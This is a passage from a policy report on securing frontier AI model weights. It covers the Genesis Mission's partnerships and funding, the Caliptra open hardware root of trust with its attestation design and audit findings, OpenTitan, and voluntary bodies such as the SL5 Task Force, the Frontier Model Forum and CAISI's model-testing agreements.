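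The members' working groups cover AI models, data standards, supercomputing and cloud infrastructure, and robotics. The department later added one on training workers. RTI describes the groups as a way to form teams for "future project agreements." The research happens in separate projects, each with its own contract, so the consortium is less like SEMATECH than its name suggests. It mainly helps members find partners, and it also tells them about funding opportunities and helps them respond together.

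### Patents, vetting and data

The order requires the energy secretary to draw up standard agreements with outside partners, including CRADAs and contracts for sharing data and models. The secretary must also set policies on trade secrets and on who owns, licenses and commercializes inventions, including those from experiments directed by AI. Outsiders who use the government's data, models or computers must follow uniform rules on access and cybersecurity and comply with classification, privacy and export-control requirements. The order also calls for "the highest standards of vetting" for users, but leaves the department to decide what that means.

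The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) sets out most of the intellectual property terms for companies that win research money. Each award uses either the standard Bayh-Dole patent clause or a simplified version, and either "open" or "proprietary" data terms. The members of a team, including any laboratory, then divide intellectual property among themselves in a second agreement. Michael Wagner, a lawyer who advises government contractors, warns that other transaction agreements let the department claim broad rights to use new inventions and require manufacturing in the United States (Wagner (2026), in *Department of Energy Selects 278 Genesis Mission Projects*).

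One clause requires an award winner to promise that, as far as it knows after reasonable checks, the data and AI systems it uses don't infringe anyone's intellectual property. A company in a dispute over its training data might hesitate to make that promise.

The vetting mostly concerns foreign ties. Foreign companies need a waiver to take part, all work must take place in the United States, and winners must give the department an updated list of project staff every year. The department can review a project for foreign influence at any time. If it finds a serious risk, it can remove a person, take back a payment or end the agreement, and the company cannot appeal the department's review decision. These checks do not replace security clearances. Scientific reports normally go on a public website unless they contain patentable or protected material, and they may not contain classified information.

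The terms are good for speed. The department posted the sample agreements in advance and reviews each project after six months. Under the version that pays by milestone, it has ten business days to accept or reject a result. A company negotiating a CRADA for tests at Sandia could wait more than ten business days for a first reply.

### What the pledges are worth

The announcements about Genesis contain several large sums that are easy to confuse:

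| Date (2026) | Amount | Who provides it | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | $293 million | Department of Energy | Call for research proposals |
| July | More than $5 billion | More than 15 federal agencies | Commitments of several kinds |
| July | More than $800 million | Consortium members | Computing, models, expertise and some cash |
| October | $159 million | Department of Energy | 12 larger "Phase II" awards |
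| October | $2.4 billion | 11 partners | AI tools and computing credits |

The largest figure comes from the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Some of the government money is still to come. For example, GovCon Wire reports that the Pentagon expects to commit over $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and over $1.3 billion in 2027.

In July the department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 proposals. Universities lead 168 of them, laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. By October, the first-year total had reached 297. Companies take part in many more projects than they lead, partly because large teams had to include a private partner (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*).

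Nvidia pledged $1 billion of the October total, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Anthropic and Google pledged $150 million each, according to *英伟达、AMD、OpenAI等巨头承诺24亿美元，特朗普政府借AI推动联邦科研* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The other six partners account for the remaining $400 million or so. The July and October pledges probably overlap, because in December Nvidia put the total from 70 partners at $2.5 billion.

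The companies' $2.4 billion is about eight times the $293 million call, but the two are not comparable. The department's money is cash that a laboratory can spend on anything in its project plan. Most of the companies' contribution is goods and services, which the company usually values itself. If a cloud provider charges $3 for an hour on an accelerator that costs it $1 to run, credits worth $150 million at the list price would cost the provider $50 million, or less if the machines would otherwise have been idle.

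Constantin (2026) reports in *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years* that Nvidia itself valued its pledge at $1 billion, an average of $200 million a year. The money will support university research, quantum computing and cloud providers that serve the government, but Nvidia has not said how much each will get. Many cloud providers are Nvidia's customers, so part of the pledge could come back to it as sales. 凤凰网 points out that it is also unclear how companies will set aside computing for scientists when it is already scarce and expensive.

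A pledge of credits commits a supplier, at most, to provide a certain amount of what it already sells. It does not commit the supplier to change the product, for example by making an accelerator tamper-resistant, or to let a laboratory examine the design. It also does not fix the price after the credits run out, when researchers may have built their work around the supplier's software.

Companies that join a funded project make a firmer commitment. They must pay at least 20 percent of the cost of research and 50 percent of the cost of demonstration projects, according to Inside Government Contracts' *DOE Announces a New Funding Opportunity Under the Genesis Mission* (2026). They can pay in kind, but the department must be able to verify the contribution when the companies apply. The department can end an agreement if the team misses a milestone. Security research would need terms like these,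 because a chip company's most useful contribution would be its engineers' time and its unreleased designs, which are harder to value than credits.

### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

The best precedent for trusting a laboratory with valuable model weights predates Genesis. In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's latest reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer with Nvidia chips. The laboratory planned to move Venado to a classified network shared with scientists at Livermore and Sandia. Antoun's presentation suggests that the move has happened.

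To run its models on Venado at Los Alamos, OpenAI had to let a copy of them leave its own computers. The arrangement resembles RAND's proposal for a secure data center that only runs finished models. But Los Alamos wanted the models for research on weapons, energy and other national security problems, and its announcement mentions no study of how to protect them. The two partners could add one fairly cheaply by having a cleared team at Los Alamos try to copy the weights from Venado and tell OpenAI what it learned.

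### More places to steal from

Working with companies also puts the laboratories' own secrets at risk. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, which appears to predate the executive order, argues that every new company or cloud service with access to shared data gives spies another way in. Laboratories keep classified weapons systems on isolated networks, but much of their AI work happens in less restricted settings. An intruder looking for a company's AI secrets there might also learn about nuclear work. The paper cites Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China that has used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts to reach sensitive data.

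The paper also warns that if hackers who only want commercial secrets break into a system near nuclear work, American officials might think the hackers are preparing an attack on the arsenal and respond much more harshly. CSIS thinks this risk could deter some adversaries. That seems optimistic, because a spy who expects to go undetected has little reason to worry about the response.

CSIS recommends strict identity checks before anyone receives data from the laboratories, and recommends keeping the most sensitive data inside them. The order's rules on access and vetting partly meet these recommendations. However, the department reviews award winners mainly for foreign influence, so a wholly American contractor with careless security could pass. CSIS gives no example of a breach caused by a partnership with an AI company, but its warning is plausible. The warning applies even more to a project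 on securing model weights, because the project's files would describe the defenses.

### Suppliers that help shape the program

Nvidia is the clearest example of a company with several roles in Genesis. It is building the department's largest supercomputer for science at Argonne National Laboratory. It is also involved in more than 170 Phase I projects, about 60 percent of the total, and all 14 Phase II projects. Nvidia's blog post *Powering the Next American Century* calls Genesis "NVIDIA's AI-for-science initiative." That may just be loose wording, but the government pays for the program and is supposed to direct it.

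The working groups create a less visible risk, because companies that help plan future projects can then compete for the awards or sell the equipment. The group on supercomputing and cloud infrastructure is the most exposed, since most of the corporate collaborators are cloud providers, according to a speaker quoted by ExecutiveGov. The sample agreements require award winners to have a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose any conflict, but a company that only sits in a working group hasn't signed such an agreement. RTI calls itself a neutral intermediary and sells no chips, but its duties include expanding the consortium, so it has little reason to turn away a large vendor.

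The mission has some safeguards against depending on one supplier. The department announced in December 2025 that anything the collaborating organizations made for Genesis would be "architecture-agnostic," meaning it should run on different companies' chips. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, also wants the laboratories to use open models, which anyone can download and adapt. In EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026), Gil estimates that about 75 percent of the text and data that the laboratories' 40,000 scientists and engineers process with AI would have to go through open models. His reason is cost, but the policy would also make it easier to leave OpenAI or Anthropic. It would do less to reduce reliance on Nvidia, whose chips run many of the open models and whose researchers are developing some for the mission.

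A laboratory that uses an open model doesn't need to keep the original weights secret, but it does need to protect any version it has trained further on sensitive data, because a thief might be able to recover some of that data from it.

Some reports have accused Gil's office of diverting money from other research to pay for Genesis. Gil disputed this in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), a November interview. Congress provided some money specifically for this kind of work, including $150 million for the laboratories to build AI models with industry, about half the amount of the March call. But the order itself provided no money, and Gil expects 15 agencies to bring their own funding to the platform next year. Unless Congress increases their budgets, some of that funding will have to come from other research. A detailed comparison of the office's budgets before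 and after the order would be better evidence than the reports or Gil's denial.

### Little research on protecting AI itself

The department's public descriptions of Genesis contain almost nothing on the security of AI infrastructure. None of the five working groups covers security, and the order does not include it among its six priority fields. The order's cybersecurity rules apply existing standards to the platform and its data but do not fund research into better ones. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) introduces the October awards. At least nine of the 12 are for unrelated work on fusion, RNA, particle physics, geothermal energy, rare-earth elements, enzymes, particle accelerators, quantum computing and rugged microchips. The microchip project, which Fermilab leads, comes closest, but its chips are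 meant to withstand radiation and extreme cold, not physical tampering.

Some of the 297 projects involve microelectronics and may be exceptions, but a company that wanted help with a secure weight module would find no obvious program to apply to.

The department could change this without a new law. The secretary could add protecting AI systems to the list of challenges at the next yearly review, and the consortium could start a working group on it. Nvidia's pledge includes staff and expertise as well as computing, so the department could ask for some of its engineers to work with Sandia on tamper resistance. The attack tests would have to happen outside the ordinary awards, because reports under those awards can't contain classified information. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that oversees the weapons laboratories, would be the natural sponsor for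 the tests. It already has its own Genesis lead, Charles Ball, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE launches Genesis consortium* (2026).

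## Caliptra, an open hardware root of trust designed by rival companies

The Genesis Mission pays for little research on protecting AI hardware, but four competing companies have already designed one piece of that protection together. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra, a small block of circuitry for data center chips, in October 2022. It is a root of trust, the part of a chip that other security functions rely on. Its main purpose is attestation, which gives a remote party cryptographic proof of a device's identity and the software it is running. Government agencies have no vote on Caliptra's technical committee, and anyone can copy the design for free.

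An AI company could use this proof to decide which machines receive its model weights. It could keep the weights encrypted and send the key only to accelerators that started with approved software.

### How a chip proves what it is running

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its hardware. It loads in stages, and an intruder who changes an early stage can hide from everything that loads later. Caliptra is therefore among the first parts of the chip to start. It has its own small processor, cryptographic circuits and a vault for keys that software can use but cannot read. The first code it runs is stored in read-only memory (ROM), which nobody can change after the chip is made.

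The project's specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, sets out how the block turns one secret into a chain of keys:

1. In the factory, the manufacturer burns a random device secret into fuses, tiny switches that nobody can reset. The fuses hold the secret in scrambled form. Each time the chip powers on, Caliptra's hardware unscrambles it, derives further secrets from it and erases the unscrambled copy.
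2. The ROM code derives a permanent key pair that identifies the chip, and the manufacturer signs a certificate for the public key. The buyer can burn in extra random data, which gives the chip a second identity. A spy who copied the device secret before delivery could not work out the private key of this second identity.
3. The ROM code checks that the manufacturer and the owner have both signed Caliptra's firmware. It then measures the first stage, which means calculating a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit. It mixes this hash and the chip's security settings with the existing secret to get a new secret, and derives a new key pair from that. Finally, it uses the previous key to sign a certificate that lists the hash.
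4. The first stage does the same for the main firmware, called the runtime. It hands the runtime a new secret and key but keeps back its own.
5. As the rest of the processor starts, each stage of its firmware sends Caliptra the hash of the next stage before running it. The runtime lists these hashes in a final certificate.

In simplified form, the secrets in steps 3 and 4 are:

c₁ = HMAC(c₀, hash of the first stage and security settings)

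c₂ = HMAC(c₁, hash of the runtime)

Here c₀ is the secret behind the chip's identity, and HMAC is a standard function that mixes a secret with other data. Nobody can calculate the result without the secret, or work back from the result to the secret. The basic method comes from an industry standard, the Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024).

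To check a chip, a remote party sends it a random number. Caliptra signs the number with the last key in the chain and returns the signature with the certificates. The remote party follows the certificates from the manufacturer's signature down to the last key, compares each hash with a list of approved values, and checks the signature on the random number. An intruder cannot replay an old answer because the number is new each time.

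### An example with altered firmware

Suppose an intruder wants an accelerator to look normal while it runs software that copies weights. The intruder changes the Caliptra runtime to report false hashes for the rest of the chip. Normally the chip would not run this version because the signatures would not match, but suppose the intruder has also stolen the signing keys.

| | Approved runtime | Altered runtime |
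|---|---|---|
| Hash | 7c41… | e09b… |
| Secret c₂ | HMAC(c₁, 7c41…) | HMAC(c₁, e09b…) |
| Resulting key pair | A | B |
| Hash in the certificate | 7c41… | e09b… |
| AI company's response | Sends the key to the weights | Sends nothing |

The altered runtime can answer the company's request, but its certificate shows a hash that is not on the approved list. The intruder could send the old certificate instead, since certificates are not secret, but this fails because the old certificate is for key A and the altered runtime has only key B. The intruder would need the first stage's private key to forge a certificate that pairs key B with the approved hash, and the first stage never passes that key on.

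The check shows only that the chip is running approved firmware, so a version with a flaw will pass until someone finds the flaw and removes that version from the list.

Data centers often update firmware without restarting the machine. A chip might move from version A to a faulty version B and then to version C, and a check of the current version would find only C. Caliptra therefore also keeps a running value. At each update, it replaces this value with a hash of the old value and the new firmware's hash, so the result depends on every version and their order. Firmware cannot reset the value without a restart. The remote party repeats the calculation from a log of the updates, and if someone has deleted version B from the log, the results won't match.

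### Who decides and who owns the design

The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data center designs, published the first draft of the Caliptra specification and still hosts the major versions. The code belongs to a project of the CHIPS Alliance, a part of the Linux Foundation that supports open chip design. The alliance (Common Hardware for Interfaces, Processors and Systems) dates from 2019 and is unrelated to the 2022 CHIPS Act.

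Anyone can attend Caliptra's weekly meeting, put the design in a chip, or contribute to the project. Contributors must first sign an agreement that licenses their contributions to the project. According to the CHIPS Alliance presentation *Caliptra*, a committee of the four founding companies settles major technical issues by a three-quarters vote. If each company has one vote, three can overrule the fourth and any two can block a change. The committee also decides how the project is governed and who may use the Caliptra trademark.

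The code carries the Apache 2.0 license, according to the project's CHIPS Alliance home page. A company can change the design, sell chips that contain it and keep the rest of the chip secret. Contributors also license any of their patents that their contributions would otherwise infringe, and a user who sues for patent infringement over the code loses that license. The founders therefore did not have to bargain over each invention, as the partners in a CRADA often do. These terms were easier to accept because Caliptra is a small part of products that sell for other reasons.

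Caliptra's funding is harder to trace. *CHIPS Alliance 2025* (Mains, 2026) mentions a Caliptra Supplemental Fund for joint investment but gives no amount. Mains retired as the alliance's executive director in March 2026, and CHIPS Alliance's *Our Vision and Priorities for 2026* announced a move to "community-driven" leadership, partly for financial reasons. This suggests that leaving a security project with a small nonprofit host is risky. Caliptra is less exposed because its founders are among the richest companies in the world and their engineers do much of the work.

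### Releases and products

| Date | Version | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 0.5 | Draft specification and first circuit code |
| February 2024 | 1.0 | Identity, measurement and attestation |
| September 2024 | 1.1 | Bug fixes and faster signature checks |
| April 2025 | 2.0 | Post-quantum signatures; a larger version that can load other firmware |
| October 2025 | 2.1 | Post-quantum key exchange; key management for storage drives |
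| 2026 | 2.2, still in development in August | Loading firmware over USB; wider testing of the circuits |

The founders went from a draft to a full release in 16 months, a good pace for hardware. Natcast opened its first building nearly two years after it was incorporated.

Post-quantum algorithms are meant to resist future quantum computers, which could break much of today's cryptography. Intruders may record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. A data center chip may also stay in use for years, and nobody can replace the code in its ROM, so its certificates carry two signatures, one conventional and one post-quantum.

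Version 2.1 also includes L.O.C.K., which Microsoft and Google developed with the drive makers Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm. It manages the keys of self-encrypting drives in hardware and can prove that a drive has erased its data. AI companies keep copies of model weights on drives, and the weights could leak if a drive is discarded or stolen. A group led by engineers from Marvell and Altera is extending this key management to the rest of the chip, so that Caliptra would supply the keys that encrypt memory and network links. CHIPS Alliance (2026) listed a session on this work at the Open Compute Project's October summit.

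The Caliptra block takes up very little space. An engineer on the project told SemiAnalysis (*Caliptra*) that an early version needed well under one square millimeter on a 7-nanometer chip. The complete 2.1 subsystem has 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62 percent of them for cryptography and key storage, according to Microsoft's *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025). At roughly four transistors per gate, and leaving out memory, that is less than 0.01 percent of the transistors in a leading AI accelerator. The cost of the chip area is a weak reason for a company to refuse Caliptra.

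The clearest examples of Caliptra on the market are server management chips. ServeTheHome reports that ASPEED's AST2700, which lets operators control a server remotely, includes Caliptra. Axiado offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in its server control chip, and Lattice (2026) describes a newer chip made with ASPEED that adds physical anti-tamper features. Management chips are a good place to start because they have privileged access to a server's other processors.

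It is less clear which AI accelerators contain the block. Google and Microsoft hoped to put it into their own chips in 2024. *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* (Menting, December 2025) reported that vendors had not yet announced individual product lines containing it, which overlooks ASPEED and Axiado but fits the larger chip companies. Nvidia has its own root of trust for each family of graphics processors. Amazon is not a founder and relies on its own security system, Nitro. Mains reports widespread adoption in cloud, memory and storage chips, but as head of the alliance had an interest in saying so.

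### Why the rivals agreed

SemiAnalysis, which spoke to engineers at the launch, traces Caliptra to a disagreement between customers. Microsoft and Google each wanted a different root of trust in the chips they bought. AMD sold to both and did not want to build two, so it brought them together. The engineers expected Microsoft and Google eventually to require Caliptra in every processor, network chip and storage controller for their data centers, which would give suppliers good reason to help write the requirement.

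The cloud companies that buy the chips also gained. They need to prove to customers that their machines are secure, and chipmakers often charge extra for the features that provide this proof. Menting argues that an open design lets cloud companies control this layer without the cost and supplier disputes of building a proprietary one. They can also hire anyone to inspect the design.

The founders kept the design small so that none of them would give up a competitive advantage. "Caliptra is not a landing pad for vendor 'value adds,'" said Hemaprabhu Jayanna, who directs product security architecture at AMD. SEMATECH's members were similarly willing to share what they knew about the machines they all bought, but not how each company used them.

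Caliptra also shows that customers can influence Nvidia. Microsoft and Google buy enormous numbers of chips, and each can set its own purchasing rules, which avoids the antitrust risk of a joint promise to buy. AI companies that rent computing from cloud providers have less power over chip design and would probably have to work through those providers.

### What reviewers have found

Microsoft paid the security company NCC Group to examine version 0.9 in August and September 2023. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) counts 26 vulnerabilities, which the Caliptra team fixed before publication. The full report by NCC Group (2023) describes several notable flaws in the part that creates identities for other components. That part was harder to audit because the current draft of the standard it depends on was open only to members of the Trusted Computing Group, so the auditors had to use an outdated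 version.

Outside researchers have since focused on Adams Bridge, the Microsoft-developed circuit that runs the post-quantum algorithms. A chip's power consumption varies slightly with the data it handles, and an attacker who measures it during many operations may be able to work out a secret key. The usual defense against this kind of side channel is masking, which splits each secret value into random shares so that no single measurement reveals it.

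*The 1-Bit Barrier is Universal* (2026) summarizes a published power-analysis attack on the version of Adams Bridge in Caliptra 2.0, and a separate code review that concluded the circuit did not split the signing key as strong masking requires. *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (2026) reports that the newer version also masks only part of the work. It protects the first of several layers of a key calculation, then recombines the split values and shuffles the order of the remaining steps among 64 possibilities. *Structural Dependency Analysis for Masked NTT Hardware* (2026) notes that the vendor considers some of these weaknesses intentional tradeoffs. Because an attacker must take measurements close to the chip, the tradeoffs are reasonable in a guarded building but poor against a state that can recruit a technician.

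By 2026, AI was finding flaws faster than human auditors had. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) presents a team of AI agents that searches open roots of trust for bugs. The tool is unrelated to Livermore's testbed of the same name. One agent studies how a project is supposed to work, then others look for flaws, try to refute each other's findings and write tests that reproduce the bugs. Maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown and relevant to security, 37 of them in Caliptra's runtime.

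Some of the 37 may be the same bug, because the study did not merge findings from separate runs. The definition also includes missing safeguards that an attacker could exploit only with some further ability, such as physical access. Caliptra's maintainers agreed only about half the time when they labeled the same findings independently, mainly because they gave different weight to whether a flaw was exploitable by itself. The results are still a serious concern, and many more bugs probably remain, because the tool found only 17 of 34 known bugs with Gemini 4 Argon, the stronger of the two models that MacDonald and colleagues tried on them.

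An open design gives attackers the same opportunity. *SYNFI* (2022) makes this point about OpenTitan, another open root of trust, and AI agents have made the search for flaws much cheaper. The Caliptra team can correct firmware quickly, and it fixed a 2026 vulnerability in version 2.1.0 with version 2.1.1 (OSV, *CVE-2026-11835*). But a flaw in the ROM or the circuits stays in every chip already sold.

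A secret design would not necessarily be safer against a state, because intelligence services can steal designs or take chips apart. Secrecy therefore hinders them less than it hinders criminals, and it also keeps out friendly researchers. But an open project should finish its AI bug searches before a chip goes into production. The tool now runs on proposed code changes in three open root-of-trust repositories, and has scanned more than 800 changes in four months.

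### Where the open model stops

For the most valuable secrets, the specification assumes that an intruder controls all the changeable software on the chip, including Caliptra's own. It also covers attackers who measure the chip's power use from outside, disturb its voltage or pour liquid nitrogen over it, but not attacks that require removing the lid of the chip's package. A state laboratory would start with such an attack, since it could then try to read the fuses and the circuits that unscramble their contents. Defending SL5 systems means planning for such a laboratory, so a secure weight module would need a casing that detects an opening and erases its contents. Caliptra does not provide one.

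The rest of the processor is also outside the project. Caliptra can report only the hashes it receives, and the specification lists false measurements from the surrounding chip as a threat without naming a defense. The larger version introduced with 2.0 reduces this problem because Caliptra loads and checks the other firmware. But those checks don't show whether the firmware is secure, and the chip company usually keeps the code secret.

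The project also does not control how manufacturers build the block into a chip. The published code cannot show whether a factory has made exactly that circuit, and the specification lets manufacturers decide how to handle device secrets on the production line. In version 1.0, someone who got between a new chip and the manufacturer's signing system could have obtained a genuine certificate for a false identity. Version 2.0 protects the certificate request.

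Caliptra's openness seriously hinders work that depends on classified knowledge. If the NSA knew of a new way to extract keys from fuses, an official could not explain it on the weekly call. The agency could propose a design change without giving a reason, but outsiders would be right to distrust an unexplained change from an intelligence service. Foreign services could also use a published fix to find the weakness in older chips.

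Caliptra's design could also grow too large. Bryan Kelly, who leads hardware security architecture at Microsoft, warned at the launch that good security technology often weakens as people add functions to it, and wanted Caliptra to stay "very clean and lean." The runtime now accepts more than 100 commands from the rest of the chip, and the project has added storage keys, recovery functions and USB. Each added command is another place for a mistake like an earlier flaw that MacDonald and colleagues describe, in which the runtime accepted some commands without checking whether the sender had permission.

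### OpenTitan

*SYNFI* describes OpenTitan as the first open-source root-of-trust chip. Its main design, Earl Grey, is a complete security chip that sits beside the main processor, and Google uses it in Chromebooks. A separate chip can protect an older processor that has no built-in root of trust, but an intruder with access to the circuit board can interfere with the connection between the two. Caliptra avoids this by sitting inside the processor.

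OpenTitan's code also protects against physical glitches. An attacker who disturbs a chip's power supply at the right moment can flip a bit and turn a "no" into a "yes," so OpenTitan represents the two answers with long numbers that differ in eight bits instead of one.

The two projects are also run differently. The nonprofit lowRISC normally supplies the chair of OpenTitan's technical committee, which also includes Google and the chipmaker Nuvoton, according to OpenTitan. OpenTitan's *Technical Charter* requires members of one governing committee to accept a nondisclosure agreement. Under the charter, a member whose seat depends on lending engineers can also lose it if those engineers do not work on the agreed plan. An AI security project could copy both rules. The first would let companies discuss unpublished flaws, though not classified ones, and the second would discourage members from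 paying for a vote and contributing no work. The projects also help each other, and lowRISC is working with Google and Microsoft on the wider testing for Caliptra 2.2.

### Government as standard setter

The government influences Caliptra mainly through cryptographic standards. NIST standardized both post-quantum algorithms the block uses. The presentation describes Caliptra 2.0 as compliant with CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of algorithms for national security systems. The specification also follows NIST's guidelines on protecting firmware, detecting changes and recovering from them. These standards helped the founders avoid some difficult arguments, because no company had to accept a rival's preferred algorithm.

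Certification gives suppliers another reason to follow the standards. Federal agencies generally have to buy cryptographic products that have passed NIST's validation programs, and the founders designed Caliptra to pass them. Each chipmaker still has to get its own product validated. Samsung engineers are working out how to do this for L.O.C.K., whose requirements differ somewhat from Caliptra's. But Caliptra 1.0 aimed only at the lowest of the four levels in FIPS 140-3, which requires almost no physical protection. The standard has therefore improved Caliptra's cryptography more than its resistance to physical attacks by a state laboratory.

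This role costs the government little and leaves the engineering to the companies. The role works when NIST can publish the full requirement, as it can for an algorithm, but no such standard yet covers tampering by states.

### The founders' power and the freedom to copy

The four founders decide the major technical questions and set the trademark rules for a design that many other companies may have to use. Microsoft is especially influential because it also developed Adams Bridge and paid for the 2023 audit. The next version could suit the founders' processors better than those of a smaller chip company.

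The license offers some protection, because anyone who dislikes a decision can copy the code and develop a separate version. The trademark makes this option less useful. Manufacturers must pass an audit before they can claim to use Caliptra, according to Keysight's webinar page *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness*, and SemiAnalysis reports that the project does not let them substitute proprietary versions of its firmware. If Microsoft and Google required the official version, a company with a separate one could not sell it to two of the largest buyers. The ban on proprietary firmware has a good security purpose, since a private version could hide a weakness, but it also protects the founders' position.

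So far there is little sign that they have abused it. Engineers from Marvell, Altera, Samsung and NXP work on important parts of the project. Rambus, which sells its own root of trust, has adapted it to the specification, according to Design & Reuse's *Rambus Enhances Enterprise-Grade Security for Data Center and AI SoCs*. The public audit is also a good sign, because Microsoft paid for a report that exposed 26 flaws in a design it had helped to write. Buyers may learn less about finished products, because under the Open Compute Project's review program a device's maker decides whether the results are published, as NCC Group explains in its guide to the process.

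The founders could make capture less likely by giving one or two committee seats to companies that contribute engineers but do not run large clouds. They could also allow use of the trademark only if the security review is published. Neither change would require federal money or a new organization.

The open license would matter most if the founders lost interest. The Commerce Department stopped almost all of Natcast's work with a letter, but nobody can withdraw the versions of Caliptra that are already public. Another group could continue from the latest version if it found engineers and funding.

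## Small partnerships and voluntary bodies already working on AI security

Caliptra's founders could put their design into chips they were already selling, but most groups now working on AI security have no product. They write standards, exchange warnings or test models. Four efforts are especially relevant: the SL5 Task Force, the Frontier Model Forum, the testing agreements between AI companies and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research.

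| | Who pays | Who takes part | What it has produced | If a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 Task Force | A nonprofit institute hosts it | Security staff from AI companies, data center operators and government | A draft SL5 standard | No penalty |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies, with charities sharing the cost of a research fund | AI companies | Grants, reports and warnings about model copying | Disapproval from other members |
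| CAISI agreements | The Commerce Department | CAISI and five AI companies | Tests of models | No formal penalty, but the government has other powers |
| British laboratory | The UK government, which also invited industry money | Intelligence and defense agencies, universities and an innovation company | Research on AI security | No penalty |

### The SL5 Task Force

The task force began in March 2025 as a project of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology. In *Security*, a talk that May, co-lead Thiergart (2025) described a group of about 40 people. By March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues counted 100 in the technical track alone, including security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. A separate group of senior people advises on direction.

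The acknowledgements in the draft standard include OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO), Anthropic's deputy CISO and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the NSA. The task force can therefore get the right people to talk, but being thanked does not mean that they or their employers endorse the draft. Omer Nevo and Gil Gekker of Irregular also contributed, so the draft is not an independent check on the research agenda by Gekker and colleagues.

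Thiergart argues that companies and government must work together to reach SL5, although companies could reach SL4 without doing so. But she thinks many of the government's usual methods would not suit AI companies. Besides the slow clearances and the citizenship rule, she objects to strict limits on what each employee may know, because they would slow research too much. She also thinks few researchers would agree to move to a data center in the desert.

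The task force wants American AI companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. They can do that only if the slowest parts are already in place, so the first draft concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff.

The buildings follow some of the rules for rooms where intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling must form one continuous barrier, and windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them. Shielding stops radio signals from escaping, and every entrance has two sets of interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind an employee. These features are much easier to build in at the start than to add to a finished data center.

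Under the draft, accelerators should control access to their own memory, encrypt the data they exchange and resist tampering. Companies have to negotiate these features with chipmakers years in advance. Links between sites need two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. The devices must meet at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, two levels above Caliptra 1.0's target.

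Staffing takes time because a company must build its own vetting system. The draft divides employees into five levels of sensitivity, and the upper two require interviews with the employee and references. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two of them must always be present.

The draft also sensibly relaxes its rules for research outside the enclaves that hold the weights. Inside them, only tested and signed code may run, and nobody may program interactively. Elsewhere on the isolated network, AI models can write and run experiments in confined environments without a full human review. A stricter rule would probably have made the standard useless to a company that wants AI to do much of its research, which is the main case the task force has in mind.

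Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether private vetting can ever be good enough, whether anyone can reliably detect data planted to corrupt a model, or whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand attack by a state. A voluntary group can identify these questions but will struggle to answer them. Only a government can check a job applicant against intelligence files, and the NSA probably knows more than any company about how states attack encryption devices.

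The Institute for Security and Technology also plans to build working prototypes and propose research partnerships with agencies such as DARPA. Foresight Institute's 2026 profile *Lisa Thiergart* says the task force builds proofs of concept and advises AI companies. The draft standard is the task force's clearest product so far.

The draft is voluntary. It lets a company's own chief security officer or site manager certify that a building complies, so a company that wanted to save money could approve its own shortcuts. By contrast, a government official approves the intelligence agencies' rooms.

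### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, which has since added members. Its website lists AI security among five areas of work, alongside biological, cyber and nuclear risks and the safety frameworks that companies publish. The Forum also runs an information-sharing program and publishes briefs and technical reports.

In April 2026 the Forum's members shared information on distillation, the copying of a model through its answers. A copier can spread its questions across many accounts and several companies, so each company may see only a small, innocent-looking part of the pattern. Sharing this information is inexpensive and requires no laboratory, but antitrust worries have limited it.

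This work is useful, but it has little to do with SL5, because a copier never needs access to the weights. The Forum's obvious weakness as a host for hardware research is that none of its members has an attack team like the NSA's, though several design their own accelerators.

The Frontier Model Forum has paid for research through the AI Safety Fund, which started in late 2023 with more than $10 million from the Forum's four founders and philanthropists. The fund supports AI safety research in general, including independent tests of what models can do. Its first manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it would wind down, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund continued, but such a change would disrupt a five-year hardware project much more than a series of small grants.

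Because government agencies do not belong to the Forum, companies can speak more freely there but have more difficulty learning about classified threats. A member that ignored the Forum's security advice would mainly risk embarrassment among its peers, and even that is doubtful because the other members would have to agree to criticize it.

### CAISI's agreements with five companies

CAISI announced its first research and testing agreements with AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. On May 5, 2026, it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the center had by then renegotiated the first two agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

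Under the new agreements, the government can examine models before and after companies release them. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, companies may supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, which lets testers see what a model could do for someone who had removed its protections, as a thief with the weights could.

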